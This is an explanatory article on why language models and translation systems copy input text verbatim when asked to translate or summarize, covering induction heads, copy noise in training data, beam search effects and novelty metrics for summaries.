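# Why language models copy verbatim input they were told to transform

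## What counts as a copying failure, and how a model copies text

Large language models produce text by continuing the text they receive. Users often give them a document to transform, asking for a translation, a summary, or a version without the names. Sometimes the model copies the document instead, whole or in long stretches. An undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Verbatim prompt completion in instruct series*, records an early case. The user ran OpenAI's example for turning notes into a summary on davinci-instruct-beta, one of the company's first models trained to follow instructions. The model repeated the notes word for word in one set of runs and summarized them in another, on the same input. In *OpenAI keeps repeating input as output*, a second forum user had similar trouble getting an article continued, and found that OpenAI's older models, which hadn't been trained to follow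 instructions and simply continued the pasted text, did better.

A copying failure is output that repeats wording from the input when the instruction required that wording to be changed or removed. It can't be identified from the output alone, because text that fails as a response to "summarize this" could be a correct response to "repeat this".

### Three things that look similar

Models also reproduce text that they memorized in training, which is called recitation. *FictionalQA* (2025), which presents a dataset for studying memorization, uses the standard test of giving a model the first part of a training passage and checking whether it produces the rest exactly. The rest is not in the prompt, so the words must come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Context copying reproduces text that is in the prompt. Both can happen at once. If a user asks for a French version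 of a famous opening paragraph and gets the English paragraph back, the model may have copied it from the prompt, recited it from memory, or both.

Some evidence suggests that reciting from memory and copying from the prompt are different processes. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, found parts of a network that can both start a recitation and keep it going, and other parts that can only keep it going. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, asked small models (1 to 2 billion parameters) factual questions, such as which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on, and put a false answer in the prompt. They computed a single direction from the difference between the models' internal activity on relevant and irrelevant contexts. By adding or subtracting this direction, they could push a model towards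 recalling the true answer or copying the false one. Copying needed a push of 3 units and worked from several places in the input. Recall needed 30, worked only at the position of the false answer, and made the output less fluent. The answers were only a word or two long, so the result may not hold for whole passages, but it suggests that these models are easily pushed into copying from the prompt.

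Copying is often correct. A translation should keep most personal names, a summary should keep the figures, and a quotation should keep its original wording. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) reports that summarization systems that borrow more words from the article also tend to score higher on automatic measures of faithfulness to it. The paper adds that this makes the scores hard to interpret, since a system can raise them just by borrowing more.

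A model may also copy text because the input contains an instruction to do so. Suppose a document for translation contains the sentence "repeat everything above in English", and the model does so. The output looks like a copying failure, but the model has followed an instruction that came from the document instead of the user. This is prompt injection, and most prompt injections produce output with little copied wording.

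### From tokens to a copied sentence

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-2-7b, a model that Meta released in 2023, splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. To turn the logits into probabilities, the program raises the number e to each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. In instruction tuning, they then train it further on requests paired with suitable responses, which makes tokens that carry out the request more probable. The tuned model still generates text one token at a time, and the user's instruction and document are both part of the earlier text that influences each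 choice.

Nearly all current models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each token position as carrying a running list of numbers, which every component in every layer reads and adds its output to. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. A head compares a query from the current position with a key at each earlier position and brings information forward from the positions that match. Because the outputs add up, a token's logit can be treated, approximately, as a sum of contributions from individual components.

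Some attention heads in a language model copy text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule that two heads in different layers carry out together. If the text A B C D is followed later by another A, the heads make B more likely as the next token.

1. In an earlier layer, a head writes onto each position a record of the token just before it. The position of B now carries the information "preceded by A".
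2. In a later layer, at the second A, the induction head's query matches that record, so its attention goes to B.
3. The head copies B forward and raises B's logit. If the model then writes B, the next lookup lands on C, and after that on D.

The rule works for any tokens, including random ones. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", induction heads promote "sat on the mat".

The rule explains how a copy continues better than how it begins. Somebody or something has to supply the second A. A French translation that begins with "Le" gives a strict version of the rule nothing to match in an English source, while a summary that opens with the article's first two words gives it a match at once. A proper name does so in either task. (Olsson and colleagues also saw heads that match tokens by similarity, which may help with translation itself.)

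Copying can compete with the task. Suppose the next word of an English-to-French translation will be either "house", copied from the source, or "maison". Copying components contribute 5 to the logit of "house", and components that serve the translation task contribute 4 to the logit of "maison". The probability of "house" is then e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁴), or about 73 percent. If the task contribution rises to 6, that probability falls to about 27 percent. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two contributions, and a modest change in either one can reverse which word is more likely. When the contributions are nearly equal, a program that draws tokens at random according to their probabilities will sometimes copy and sometimes translate. That would fit the forum user's two sets of runs, though the thread does not establish the cause.

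Once copying starts, it becomes more likely to continue. Each copied token is the cue for the next lookup, and it also lengthens the stretch where output and source agree, which gives the network more to match. In the same illustration, if the copying contribution rose from 5 to 6 and then 7 while the task contribution stayed at 4, the copied token's share of the probability would rise from 73 percent to 88 and then 95.

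Measurements of repetition support the same conclusion. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in the prompt of LLaMA-7B, an older model. The probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They then kept only some of a sentence's tokens fixed and randomized the rest. When two fixed tokens were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from near 0 to about 0.4 within several repetitions. With other tokens between them, the gain was about 0.2. The effect was stronger with four fixed tokens, because every earlier token strengthens all the later ones. The team traced this tendency to ordinary prose. In 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again, and a model trained to predict such text learns this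 pattern.

An earlier paper on the same effect, *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), found that sentences that were more probable to begin with reinforce themselves more, so a program that always picks the top-scoring token is especially likely to get stuck in a loop. The effect also appears in newer models. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested systems that listen and talk at once, and found that inserting the word "purple" into a system's recent speech made it say "purple" again, and that more insertions made it do so more often. All this work concerns text that has already occurred several times, whereas a document to be translated usually appears in the prompt only once. The feedback can therefore explain why a copy continues to the end of a paragraph, but it explains the copy's first few words much less well.

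### How researchers tie a behaviour to a component

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what depends on it. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted artificial sequences from patterns in the prompt. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters dropped to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Switching off an equal number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference. This control matters because damage of any sort can spoil a prediction.

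Activation patching inserts a component's output from one prompt into the model's processing of another. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, ran four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters on a prompt with a repeated sequence, and on a corrupted version whose first half held different tokens, so there was nothing to copy. They inserted one head's output from the intact run into the corrupted run and measured how much the probability of the missing token rose. A rise meant that the head carried information about that token. They used this to distinguish heads that copy token by token from heads that carry a whole word's meaning. In their ablations, they replaced a head's output with its average over 1,024 random documents, which disturbs the rest of the network less than replacing it with zero would.

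Neither technique fully explains a behaviour. Barez and colleagues say an identified circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 percent of a behaviour's variation. They also note that networks often have redundant routes to the same output, so a component can matter and still look dispensable when someone removes it alone. Large models pose a further problem. Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence for induction heads in small models but relied mainly on correlations in large ones.

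The best evidence of how current frontier models copy text is behavioural. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on reproducing 1,000-token strings, built by repeating a short block and then changing some tokens at random. The more blocks survived unchanged, the worse all three models copied. Repetition would cause this difficulty if a model found its place by matching the last few tokens, which occur in many places, but not if it tracked its exact position in the string. The researchers could examine attention directly only in small models they had trained themselves, where they saw a mixture of the two methods.

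### Measuring copying

The simplest measure is exact match, which checks whether the output is identical to the input or contains a string that it should not. It suits redaction, where the user wants most of the text kept but one remaining telephone number is a failure. However, it misses a copy that differs by even one character. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a study of recitation, reports a passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly but an 86 percent chance of reproducing with at most five small edits.

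N-gram overlap is a less strict measure. It is the share of word sequences of length n in the output that also occur in the input, and it depends heavily on n. *Multi-News* (2019) reports that in the reference summaries of CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news articles, only 19.5 percent of single words are absent from the article, but 82.8 percent of four-word sequences are. The same summaries therefore have high overlap when n is 1 and low overlap when n is 4.

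*Newsroom* (2018) avoids having to choose n by defining two measures on the stretches of text that a summary shares with its article. Coverage is the fraction of the summary's words that belong to such a stretch. Density is the sum of the squared lengths of the stretches, divided by the number of words in the summary, so long stretches count for more. A ten-word summary with shared stretches of three and four words has coverage 0.7 and density (9 + 16) / 10 = 2.5. If the seven shared words were all separate, coverage would be the same but density would be 0.7.

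Translation researchers measure copying with a copy rate, which *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) defines as the number of words in a translation that also occur in the source sentence, divided by the length of the translation. The rate should be above zero because some words are correctly kept. It was 8.5 percent in the human reference translations of an English-German test set. Proper nouns accounted for 5.7 points of that, and the rest included numerals and words such as "in" that the two languages share. The paper therefore adds an error rate, the share of copied words that do not appear in the reference translation. This handles legitimate reuse well where a reference exists, but it also penalizes copied words that another good translator might have kept. An average over a test set can also hide whether a system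 copies a little in every sentence or returns one sentence in fifty unchanged.

Wording-based measures share two weaknesses. First, they reward paraphrase. *GENIE* (2026), a comparison of novelty measures, reports that an index of this kind reacts to mere rewording, so a "summary" that keeps everything but swaps the vocabulary would score well. Second, they count accidental overlaps as copying. Eisenstadt, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *To Copy or Not to Copy*, studied programs that speed up a model by guessing that it is about to repeat earlier text. On reasoning-heavy tasks, chance overlaps triggered more than half of the guesses. The team instead trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, and it recognized copying almost perfectly. However, its training labels came from verbatim runs of five tokens or more, so the accuracy is partly agreement with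 another overlap measure, and the classifier has no information about whether the user wanted a copy.

### Four tests of a shared cause

A model may leave a sentence untranslated, summarize an article in the article's own words, or leave a name in a file it was told to redact. These failures could all come from one process, or they could have separate causes and look alike in the output. Four tests help distinguish these two possibilities.

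1. The same components are involved. Switching off a given set of heads should reduce each failure, and by more than switching off random heads does. Because induction heads take part in almost any text that repeats itself, they might carry out copies that quite different faults had set off. The components that decide whether a copy starts are therefore better evidence than those that continue it.
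2. One intervention changes several failures. A change that developers fit to untranslated sentences should also reduce leaked names, with no further adjustment, and should leave legitimate reuse alone. A blanket penalty on every word of the source would not count as such a change: it works against copying whatever the cause, and so also against the names and figures that ought to stay.
3. The failures respond alike to model size and training. Yan and colleagues found that repetition reinforces itself more strongly in larger models. A failure that becomes rarer with size must then have something else working against it, and if one failure shrinks while another grows, a single cause has to explain the difference.
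4. The failures have the same origin in training data. Ordinary prose that repeats its own words is one possible source of a copying habit. A translation corpus with untranslated lines in it is another, and cleaning up that corpus should cure a translation system without changing how a model summarizes.

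## Translation: systems that return the source sentence

Translation offers the strongest evidence about causes, because researchers have changed the training data of neural machine translation systems and counted the copies that followed. Most of these systems came before general-purpose language models. Such a system learns from millions of sentence pairs, each with a source sentence in one language and a target sentence in another. It takes no instructions and only translates, so when it returns a German sentence to a user who wanted English, a misunderstood request can't be the cause.

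Developers collect many of the pairs from the web with programs that match pages in two languages. Websites leave menus, copyright notices and sometimes longer passages untranslated, so the program pairs some sentences with themselves, which is called copy noise. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, read 200 German-English pairs from a raw web crawl. In 4 percent, the two sides were identical. Another 20 percent had both sides in the same language, half of them German and half English. Only 23 percent of the 200 pairs were acceptable. Developers filter crawls like this before training, but some copies get through.

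### What copy noise does to a translation system

In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) found copies in 1.1 to 2.0 percent of the training pairs in two standard collections, one English-German and one English-French. They counted a pair as a copy if at least half of the different words in it appeared on both sides. In a blind comparison, professional translators preferred their English-French system's output 46 percent of the time and human translations 42 percent. But 2.6 to 3.5 percent of the system's outputs were copies, a higher rate than in the training data.

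The team found the problem by accident while plotting the probability of sampled translations against their quality. One cluster had extremely high probability but very low quality. It consisted of near-verbatim copies of the English source, a sentence announcing the first nine episodes of a series.

To check that the training copies were responsible, they took 270,000 English-German sentence pairs of news commentary that contained no copies, replaced a chosen share of the German targets with the English source, and trained new systems on the result. They scored the output with BLEU, the usual automatic measure at the time. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many of an output's sequences of one to four words also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. An untranslated sentence scores near 0 because it shares little with the reference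 except names and figures. When 1 percent of the training pairs were copies, the score fell by as much as 3.3 points, depending on the search method used to produce the output. For comparison, Khayrallah and Koehn's neural system and their older, statistical one differed by 3.2 points.

Khayrallah and Koehn translated from German to English. They kept a clean corpus whole and added untranslated German sentences to it.

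| Untranslated pairs added, as a share of the clean corpus | Neural system (BLEU) | Statistical system (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 24.0 |
| 5% | 17.6 | 23.8 |
| 10% | 11.2 | 23.9 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 23.8 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 23.4 |
| 100% | 3.2 | 21.1 |

When they added 10 percent, 57 percent of the neural system's outputs were closer to the source than to the reference translation, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. At 20 percent, 60 percent of the outputs were exact copies of the source. The statistical systems, which assemble a translation from a table of phrase pairs, never copied more than one sentence of the test set exactly.

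Other kinds of bad data did much less damage. Doubling the corpus with mismatched sentences lowered the neural system's score by 1.9 points, and doubling it with pairs that had French in place of the English lowered it by 2.2. Pairs with the same English sentence on both sides lowered the score by at most half a point, whereas pairs with the same German sentence on both sides ruined the system. The system had probably learned that German input is sometimes followed by the same German, rather than learning to copy in general. However, all the test sentences were German, so it might also have copied English input. A habit this specific to the training pairs gives little reason to expect copying in other tasks, such as summarization.

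### How a rare copy becomes the likeliest output

A system can copy too much even if it has learned the right probability for copying. When Ott and colleagues drew outputs at random according to their models' probabilities, whole and partial copies together appeared about as often as copies did in training. Translation programs usually search for the single most probable output instead, and copies become more common as a result.

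Suppose a model gives a copy of the source a probability of 0.01 and divides the other 0.99 equally among N good translations. Each translation then has a probability of 0.99/N, so the copy is the most likely single output when N is greater than 99. With 1,000 good translations, each has a probability of 0.00099, and the copy is about ten times as likely as any of them. A program that samples from the model will return the copy only about 1% of the time, while one that finds the most likely output will return it every time.

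Borgeaud and Emerson (2019), in *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation*, compare this to vote splitting. Good translations resemble one another and divide the probability among them, while the copy has no near-identical alternatives to share its probability with.

A sentence can easily have a hundred translations, since seven independent choices between two wordings already give 2⁷ = 128. Short sentences may have fewer. The English-French training data contained one sentence, about a president cutting off a speaker, nearly 800 times, with 36 different translations. If those 36 were equally likely, each would have a probability of almost 3 percent, and a copy at 1 percent would be less likely than any of them. But most sentences are longer than that one. The five best candidates that the English-French system found for a sentence together held about 5 percent of the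 probability on one test set and 15 percent on another, an average of 1 to 3 percent each, which is close to the share of copies in the training data.

Better training therefore would not necessarily remove the copies. Yoshida's doctoral thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2023), explains this with the example of a television broadcast in which one frame in 1,000 drops out and leaves the screen black. If more than 1,000 real frames are equally likely to come next, the most likely single frame is the black one, even for a model that fits the broadcast perfectly. The thesis applies the same reasoning to empty translations, which earlier researchers had found to be one system's most likely output for 51.8 percent of its inputs. Yoshida proposes searching for the most likely output among those that are not defective.

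### Why a wider search finds more copies

No program can check every possible sentence, so translation systems search approximately. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step and never revises that choice. Beam search keeps the k best partial outputs, extends each by one token, keeps the k best results, and repeats until the outputs are complete. The number k is called the beam width, and greedy decoding is beam search with a beam width of 1.

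A wider beam finds outputs that the model considers more probable, so it ought to improve translations. For the English-French system of Ott and colleagues, it increased the copying:

| Beam width | Outputs that were copies |
|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 2.6% |
| 5 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 3.5% |

In the experiment with added copies, 1 percent copy noise lowered the score by 3.3 BLEU points at beam width 20. With 10 percent noise, every beam search lost more than half its score, and only greedy decoding did better.

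The team found the reason by looking at the probability of a copy token by token. At the first position, the model gave the source's first word a very low probability, about equal to the share of copies in training. After three copied tokens, it was almost certain of each further one. Greedy decoding therefore rarely starts a copy, because some word in the target language nearly always beats the source's first word. A beam of width 20 can keep that word as one of its twenty candidates. From then on the copy loses almost no probability, while the translations keep losing some at every step. If a copy starts at 0.01 and stays there, and each token of the best translation has a probability of 0.8, the translation falls behind at the 21st token, since 0.8²¹ is about 0.009. (These numbers are illustrative.)

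This does not explain all the copies, since even greedy decoding produced them in 2.6 percent of outputs. Some may have come from sentences that open with a name, where the first word of the source is also the correct first word of the translation. A copy can then begin without the model choosing an unlikely word. The team did not test this.

Removing low-scoring pairs from the training data greatly reduced the damage from wide beams, and so did discarding any finished candidate that overlapped with the source by half or more. Together, the two remedies raised the best score by 0.5 BLEU points over the original system. The overlap rule blocks copying whatever its cause, so its success is weak evidence about why models copy. Filtering the data is better evidence, although the filter also removes other kinds of bad data.

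Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, kept the same models and changed only the method of choosing an output. Minimum Bayes risk decoding draws a pool of outputs at random, here usually 100, compares each with all the others, and returns the one most similar to the others on average. When about 10 percent of the training pairs were copies, beam search of width 5 returned copies about 50 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for minimum Bayes risk decoding.

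For example, suppose 10 of 100 outputs in the pool are copies, and similarity is 0.5 between two translations, 0.1 between a copy and a translation, and 1 between two copies. A copy's average similarity to the pool is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and a translation's is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. With these numbers, the method would choose a copy only if copies made up more than about 31 percent of the pool. In the experiments, the method beat beam search by a large margin when 5 to 25 percent of the training pairs were copies. On clean data it was generally no better than beam search, and Müller and Sennrich point out that developers can easily remove copies from a training set.

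These systems were transformers. Ott and colleagues used convolutional networks, and Khayrallah and Koehn used recurrent ones, both older designs. The same failure appeared in all three architectures, so it doesn't depend on a transformer's attention heads. In each case, the systems learned to copy from untranslated pairs in the training data, and searching for the likeliest output made them copy more often.

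### Large language models that answer in the wrong language

General-purpose language models are less exposed to both causes of copying, which are untranslated pairs in the training data and wide beam search. They learn most of what they know about languages from ordinary text and need few translated pairs. In *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation* (2023), Xu, Kim and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B further on English-Russian pairs. The model's score on COMET, an automatic metric that agrees with human judges better than BLEU does, was highest after 10,000 to 100,000 pairs and fell with 5 million or more. Their final system used only 58,000 pairs, all written by humans, and it is much easier to keep copies out of a set that small. Language models also commonly generate text by sampling or greedy decoding, without a wide beam.

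Language models sometimes fail to translate. *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding* (Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi, 2023) reports tests in which the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat were asked to translate English sentences into German. The researchers used greedy decoding and began every response with an English phrase announcing the translation. The models very often continued in English, and including an example translation in the prompt did not prevent this. Results for French were similar. The English opening phrase may have contributed, since it comes right before the point where the German should start, but the researchers did not test the prompt without it.

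Off-target translation is output in a language other than the one requested. It includes copies of the source, rewordings of the source in its own language, and text in a third language. When the source is English, a program that identifies languages can't tell a copy from a rewording. Sennrich and colleagues checked the language of Llama's output but not its overlap with the source, so their results don't show how much of the off-target output was copied.

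Their tests of two specialized translation models separate the cases better, because almost all the sources were in languages other than English. Out of 57,684 outputs, a model called M2M-100 produced 260 in English and 55 in the source language. Only the 55, about one output in a thousand, could be copies of whole sentences, so the model's most common failure, English output, was not copying. Sennrich and colleagues connect it to earlier findings that English dominates the training data of multilingual systems. Some of the 55 probably weren't copies either, since many came from translating Croatian into Serbian, and a program has trouble telling those languages apart. A second model, SMaLL-100, produced 54 outputs in English and 63 in the source language.

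To reduce both, the team used language-contrastive decoding. At each step, the program computes the probability of every token twice, once with the real request and once with a request for a language it wants to avoid. It multiplies the second probability by a weight and subtracts it from the first. Suppose "house" has a probability of 0.5 when the user asks for German and 0.9 when the request is for English, while "Haus" has 0.4 and 0.02. With a weight of 0.5, "house" scores 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 and "Haus" scores 0.4 − 0.01 = 0.39, so the German word wins. A surname with a probability of 0.9 under both requests would score 0.45 and still beat every alternative. With a weight of 0.9 it would score only 0.09, and might lose. (Again, these are illustrative numbers.)

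Llama's off-target rate generally fell as the weight rose. Translation quality improved slightly with moderate weights and declined above 0.7. For M2M-100, the team combined this method with one that penalizes any output that would be just as likely for an unrelated source sentence. English outputs fell from 260 to 88 and source-language outputs from 55 to 28. Used alone, the penalty for unrelated sources raised English outputs to 375 and left 47 source-language outputs, so it did not produce this drop. It makes sense that this penalty does little against copies, since a copy is likely only for the sentence it copies.

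One intervention reduced two failures, which was one of the tests for a shared cause. But this is weak evidence, because the method penalizes output in an unwanted language regardless of what caused it.

### Where the switch to another language fails

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, examined the internal activity of Llama3-8B while it answered in the wrong language. They gave the model questions and requests in 15 languages, expecting answers in the same language. On average, about 40 percent of the lines it wrote were in the right language, with 75 percent for Portuguese and 15 percent for Hindi. Most of the wrong lines were in English. The task was ordinary conversation, not translation, and an English answer to an Arabic question can't be a copy of the question, so the experiment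 separates the choice of language from copying.

The team used a tool that turns the network's state after each layer into a guess at the next token. In the early and middle layers, the top guesses were mostly English words, whatever the language of the prompt. Words in the right language overtook the English ones in the last few layers when the model answered correctly, but not when it was about to switch to English by mistake.

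The researchers replaced the first token of each unwanted language switch with the token that a version of the model with multilingual training chose for the same prompt. This raised the share of lines in the right language from 40 to 73 percent. Ott and colleagues saw a similar pattern in copied translations, where the first few tokens largely determined the rest.

They then looked for the responsible components among the network's feed-forward neurons, which process each position separately, unlike attention heads. They picked the 100 neurons whose influence on the unwanted switches had dropped most in the multilingual version and set their output to zero. The share of correct lines across the 14 languages other than English rose from 36 to 78 percent. Zeroing the 100 neurons that most often ranked as important to the switches had no effect, so disabling neurons does not by itself explain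 the improvement. The model's scores on two general language tests fell by 1.5 and 0.2 points.

This suggests how an English-to-German translation could turn into a copy. If the last layers fail to switch to German, the first word may come out in English. If that word matches the start of the source, induction heads can copy the rest. This is a hypothesis that combines separate findings. Nie and colleagues did not study translation, and they did not measure whether copying heads took over after the output switched language. Attention heads also help set the output language, so the failure could start there too.

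### How often newer models still do it

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, tested 15 models on 22 language pairs, with 3,000 sentences per pair. Most of the models were open-weight language models from 2024 and 2025, so the rates below don't describe the strongest models of late 2026. Qian and Scherrer tried three prompts: one that gave only the names of the two languages and the text, one that asked for a translation, and one that also told the model to output only the target text. The table gives the share of outputs in the wrong language for six of the models.

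| Model | Bare prompt | Request to translate | Request for the translation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (chat mode) | 11.65% | not tested | 0.37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.82% | 31.82% | 0.46% |
| Qwen3 30B (instruct) | 1.18% | 0.64% | 0.68% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.67% | 15.87% | 4.03% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15.22% | 8.08% | 4.10% |
| T5Gemma XL | 25.41% | 19.35% | 14.23% |

The high rates for the bare prompt are misleading, so the last column is the best guide. Gemma added explanations to 97 percent of its outputs, and a language identification program can classify a correct Czech translation as English when several lines of English follow it.

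Qian and Scherrer did not count copies separately, but a source returned whole would nearly always be in the wrong language. The last column is therefore a rough upper limit on how often these models returned the entire source, about one output in 270 for DeepSeek and one in seven for T5Gemma. The true rates could be much lower. The column would not include sentences with only a few untranslated words.

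Size does not explain the differences well. Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters had a rate of 4.10 percent, while the newer Qwen3 with 4 billion had 0.77 percent. Letting a model reason before it answers did not reliably help either. DeepSeek's rate rose from 0.37 to 1.90 percent in its reasoning mode.

Translation was worst for languages with little training data, but not mainly because of copying. Tower-Plus, a model specialized in translation, scored 39.6 BLEU from English into German and 0.5 from English into Tamil. Yet only 0.58 percent of all its outputs, about 380, were in the wrong language. Even if all of these came from the Tamil task, they would make up only 13 percent of the 3,000 Tamil translations, so the great majority of its Tamil failures must have been something other than English text.

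Qian and Scherrer looked for a cause in the models' vocabularies. For each language, they computed the share of a model's tokens that occur in a sample of text in that language. The Arabic sample, for instance, used 2,469 of one Qwen model's 151,669 tokens, or 1.63 percent. They treat this share as an indirect measure of how much of the language was in the training data. For two models whose developers have published the actual amounts, ranking the languages by either measure gave roughly the same order. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had notably low shares in nearly all the models, and translation quality dropped for language pairs that included them. In every model except DeepSeek's chat mode, higher shares were associated with better translations. Qian and Scherrer note that this is a correlation. It concerns translation quality in general, not copying specifically.

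### Does copy noise explain the language models' failures?

The likeliest-output part of the explanation also applies to any other model that spreads its probability over many good answers. Yoshida computed the likeliest outputs of LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model that Meta trained only to continue text. For one prompt, about getting a new puppy, the likeliest output was an exact repetition of the prompt. A developer who ran a wide beam search on such a model could expect more copies.

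Wide beams can't explain why Llama 2 Chat answered in English, because Sennrich and colleagues used greedy decoding. Copy noise doesn't explain why M2M-100 produced English from non-English sources, or why Llama3-8B answered Hindi questions in English. A general tendency to produce English explains these cases more simply. When the source is English, the same tendency would produce text that looks like copying and may become copying after a few words.

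Untranslated pairs could still play a part when a language model returns a source that isn't English. Web training text contains such pairs, and Sennrich and colleagues cite copies in training data as a known reason why translation systems return the source. Testing this would require repeating Khayrallah and Koehn's experiment on a language model by adding untranslated pairs to its instruction tuning, having it translate between two languages other than English, and counting the copies under greedy decoding. None of the language-model studies described here did this, so the copy-noise explanation is plausible but untested for these models.

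## Summaries and reasoning traces that reuse the source's wording

A translation that repeats its source has failed, but a summary that repeats parts of an article may still be good. An extractive summary consists of sentences or phrases lifted from the document, while an abstractive summary restates the content in new words. According to *FEQA* (2020), a paper on checking summaries for invented content, this restating can range from lightly editing one sentence to condensing several. "Summarize this" doesn't specify which kind of summary the user wants, so overlap with the article is a copying failure only if the request ruled it out.

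### Measuring new wording

The usual measure is novelty, or 100 percent minus the n-gram overlap. Suppose a news item reads: "The council voted on Tuesday to close the old bridge. Engineers had found cracks in its supports." Its summary reads: "The council will close the bridge because engineers found cracks." Two of the summary's ten words, "will" and "because", are missing from the source, so its novelty is 20 percent for single words. Six of its nine word pairs (67 percent) are new, including "the bridge", since the source has "the old bridge". All eight of its three-word sequences are new. A summary that repeated the second sentence would score 0 on all three measures.

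The summaries that models learn from differ widely in how much of their wording is new. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) compared reference summaries with their articles word by word, using 50 articles from each of two standard news collections. About 17 percent of the summary content was new in CNN/DailyMail and 39 percent in XSum, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. A system that takes 80 percent of its summaries' words from the articles would therefore look normal on CNN/DailyMail but extractive on XSum.

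Katwe and colleagues propose an abstraction ratio to allow for this, which divides the cube of the summary's novelty by the cube of the reference's. A summary with 10 percent new words, set against a reference with 20 percent, gets 0.1³ / 0.2³ = 1/8. Cubing separates near-copies from one another, but it also makes this summary look eight times less abstractive than the reference when it has half the novelty. They treat ratios well above 1 as a warning of invented content. By that rule, 22 of 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries by a Pegasus model trained on XSum were at high risk. The ratio can't distinguish an invented fact from a correct paraphrase, though, so it can only pick out summaries for a person to check.

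Models may learn from their reference summaries how much to copy. In the same tests, two models trained on CNN/DailyMail took 97 percent of their words from the article on both CNN/DailyMail and XSum, even though only 61 percent of the words in XSum's references come from the article. Pegasus took 68 percent on XSum and 75 percent on CNN/DailyMail. These results are consistent with this explanation, but the models also differ in their earlier training.

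In *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025), versions of the multilingual model mT5 that were trained to summarize news copied far more than their human examples did, and extra examples of copying did not consistently make them copy more. The human summaries had 64 percent new words in Sorani Kurdish, 50 percent in Haitian Creole and 69 percent in Armenian. Summaries from models trained only on human summaries had 9, 13 and 18 percent. Adding training summaries produced by an extractive system changed these figures to 11, 10 and 22 percent. In translation, by contrast, a small share of untranslated training pairs was enough to produce copies.

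### Models compared with human summarizers

Some review articles have annotated bibliographies, where the author adds a sentence or so about what a cited paper found. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, collected 35,626 of these notes, mostly from biology and medicine, and matched each with the cited paper's abstract. They had five open-weight models summarize the same abstracts. Each prompt included five worked examples and gave the length of the researcher's note. The table shows the average share of n-grams absent from the abstract.

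| Writer | Single words | Word pairs | Three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 46.1% | 86.3% | 95.1% |
| Llama 4 | 39.9% | 81.6% | 92.7% |
| gpt-oss | 39.2% | 80.9% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 37.7% | 80.7% | 92.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.4% | 77.1% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 33.5% | 73.8% | 87.9% |

People introduced more new wording than every model at every n-gram length. The gap is 6 to 13 points for single words but only 2 to 7 points for three-word sequences. Even DeepSeek-R1 took only about one in eight of its three-word sequences from the abstract. The models kept closer to the abstract's vocabulary than people did, but on average they did not copy its sentences.

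Length doesn't account for the difference. Most of the models wrote much more than the researchers, but Gemma 3 averaged 29 words against the researchers' 25, and its novelty was still almost 11 points lower for single words. A better explanation, which Lyu and Ke raise, is that the researchers may have read the full papers and borrowed words from them. Lyu and Ke also asked the models for concise and accurate annotations, not for new wording, so a model that kept the abstract's terms was still following its instructions.

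One of their side results is closer to a copying failure. They checked how many of each summary's three-word sequences also occurred in the five worked examples, which described other papers. Depending on the model, 87 to 96 percent of the summaries shared none. But every sequence in the worst DeepSeek-R1 summary also occurred in the examples, as did 95 percent of those in the worst Qwen3 summary. Only 0.19 percent of DeepSeek-R1's summaries shared more than a tenth of their sequences with the examples.

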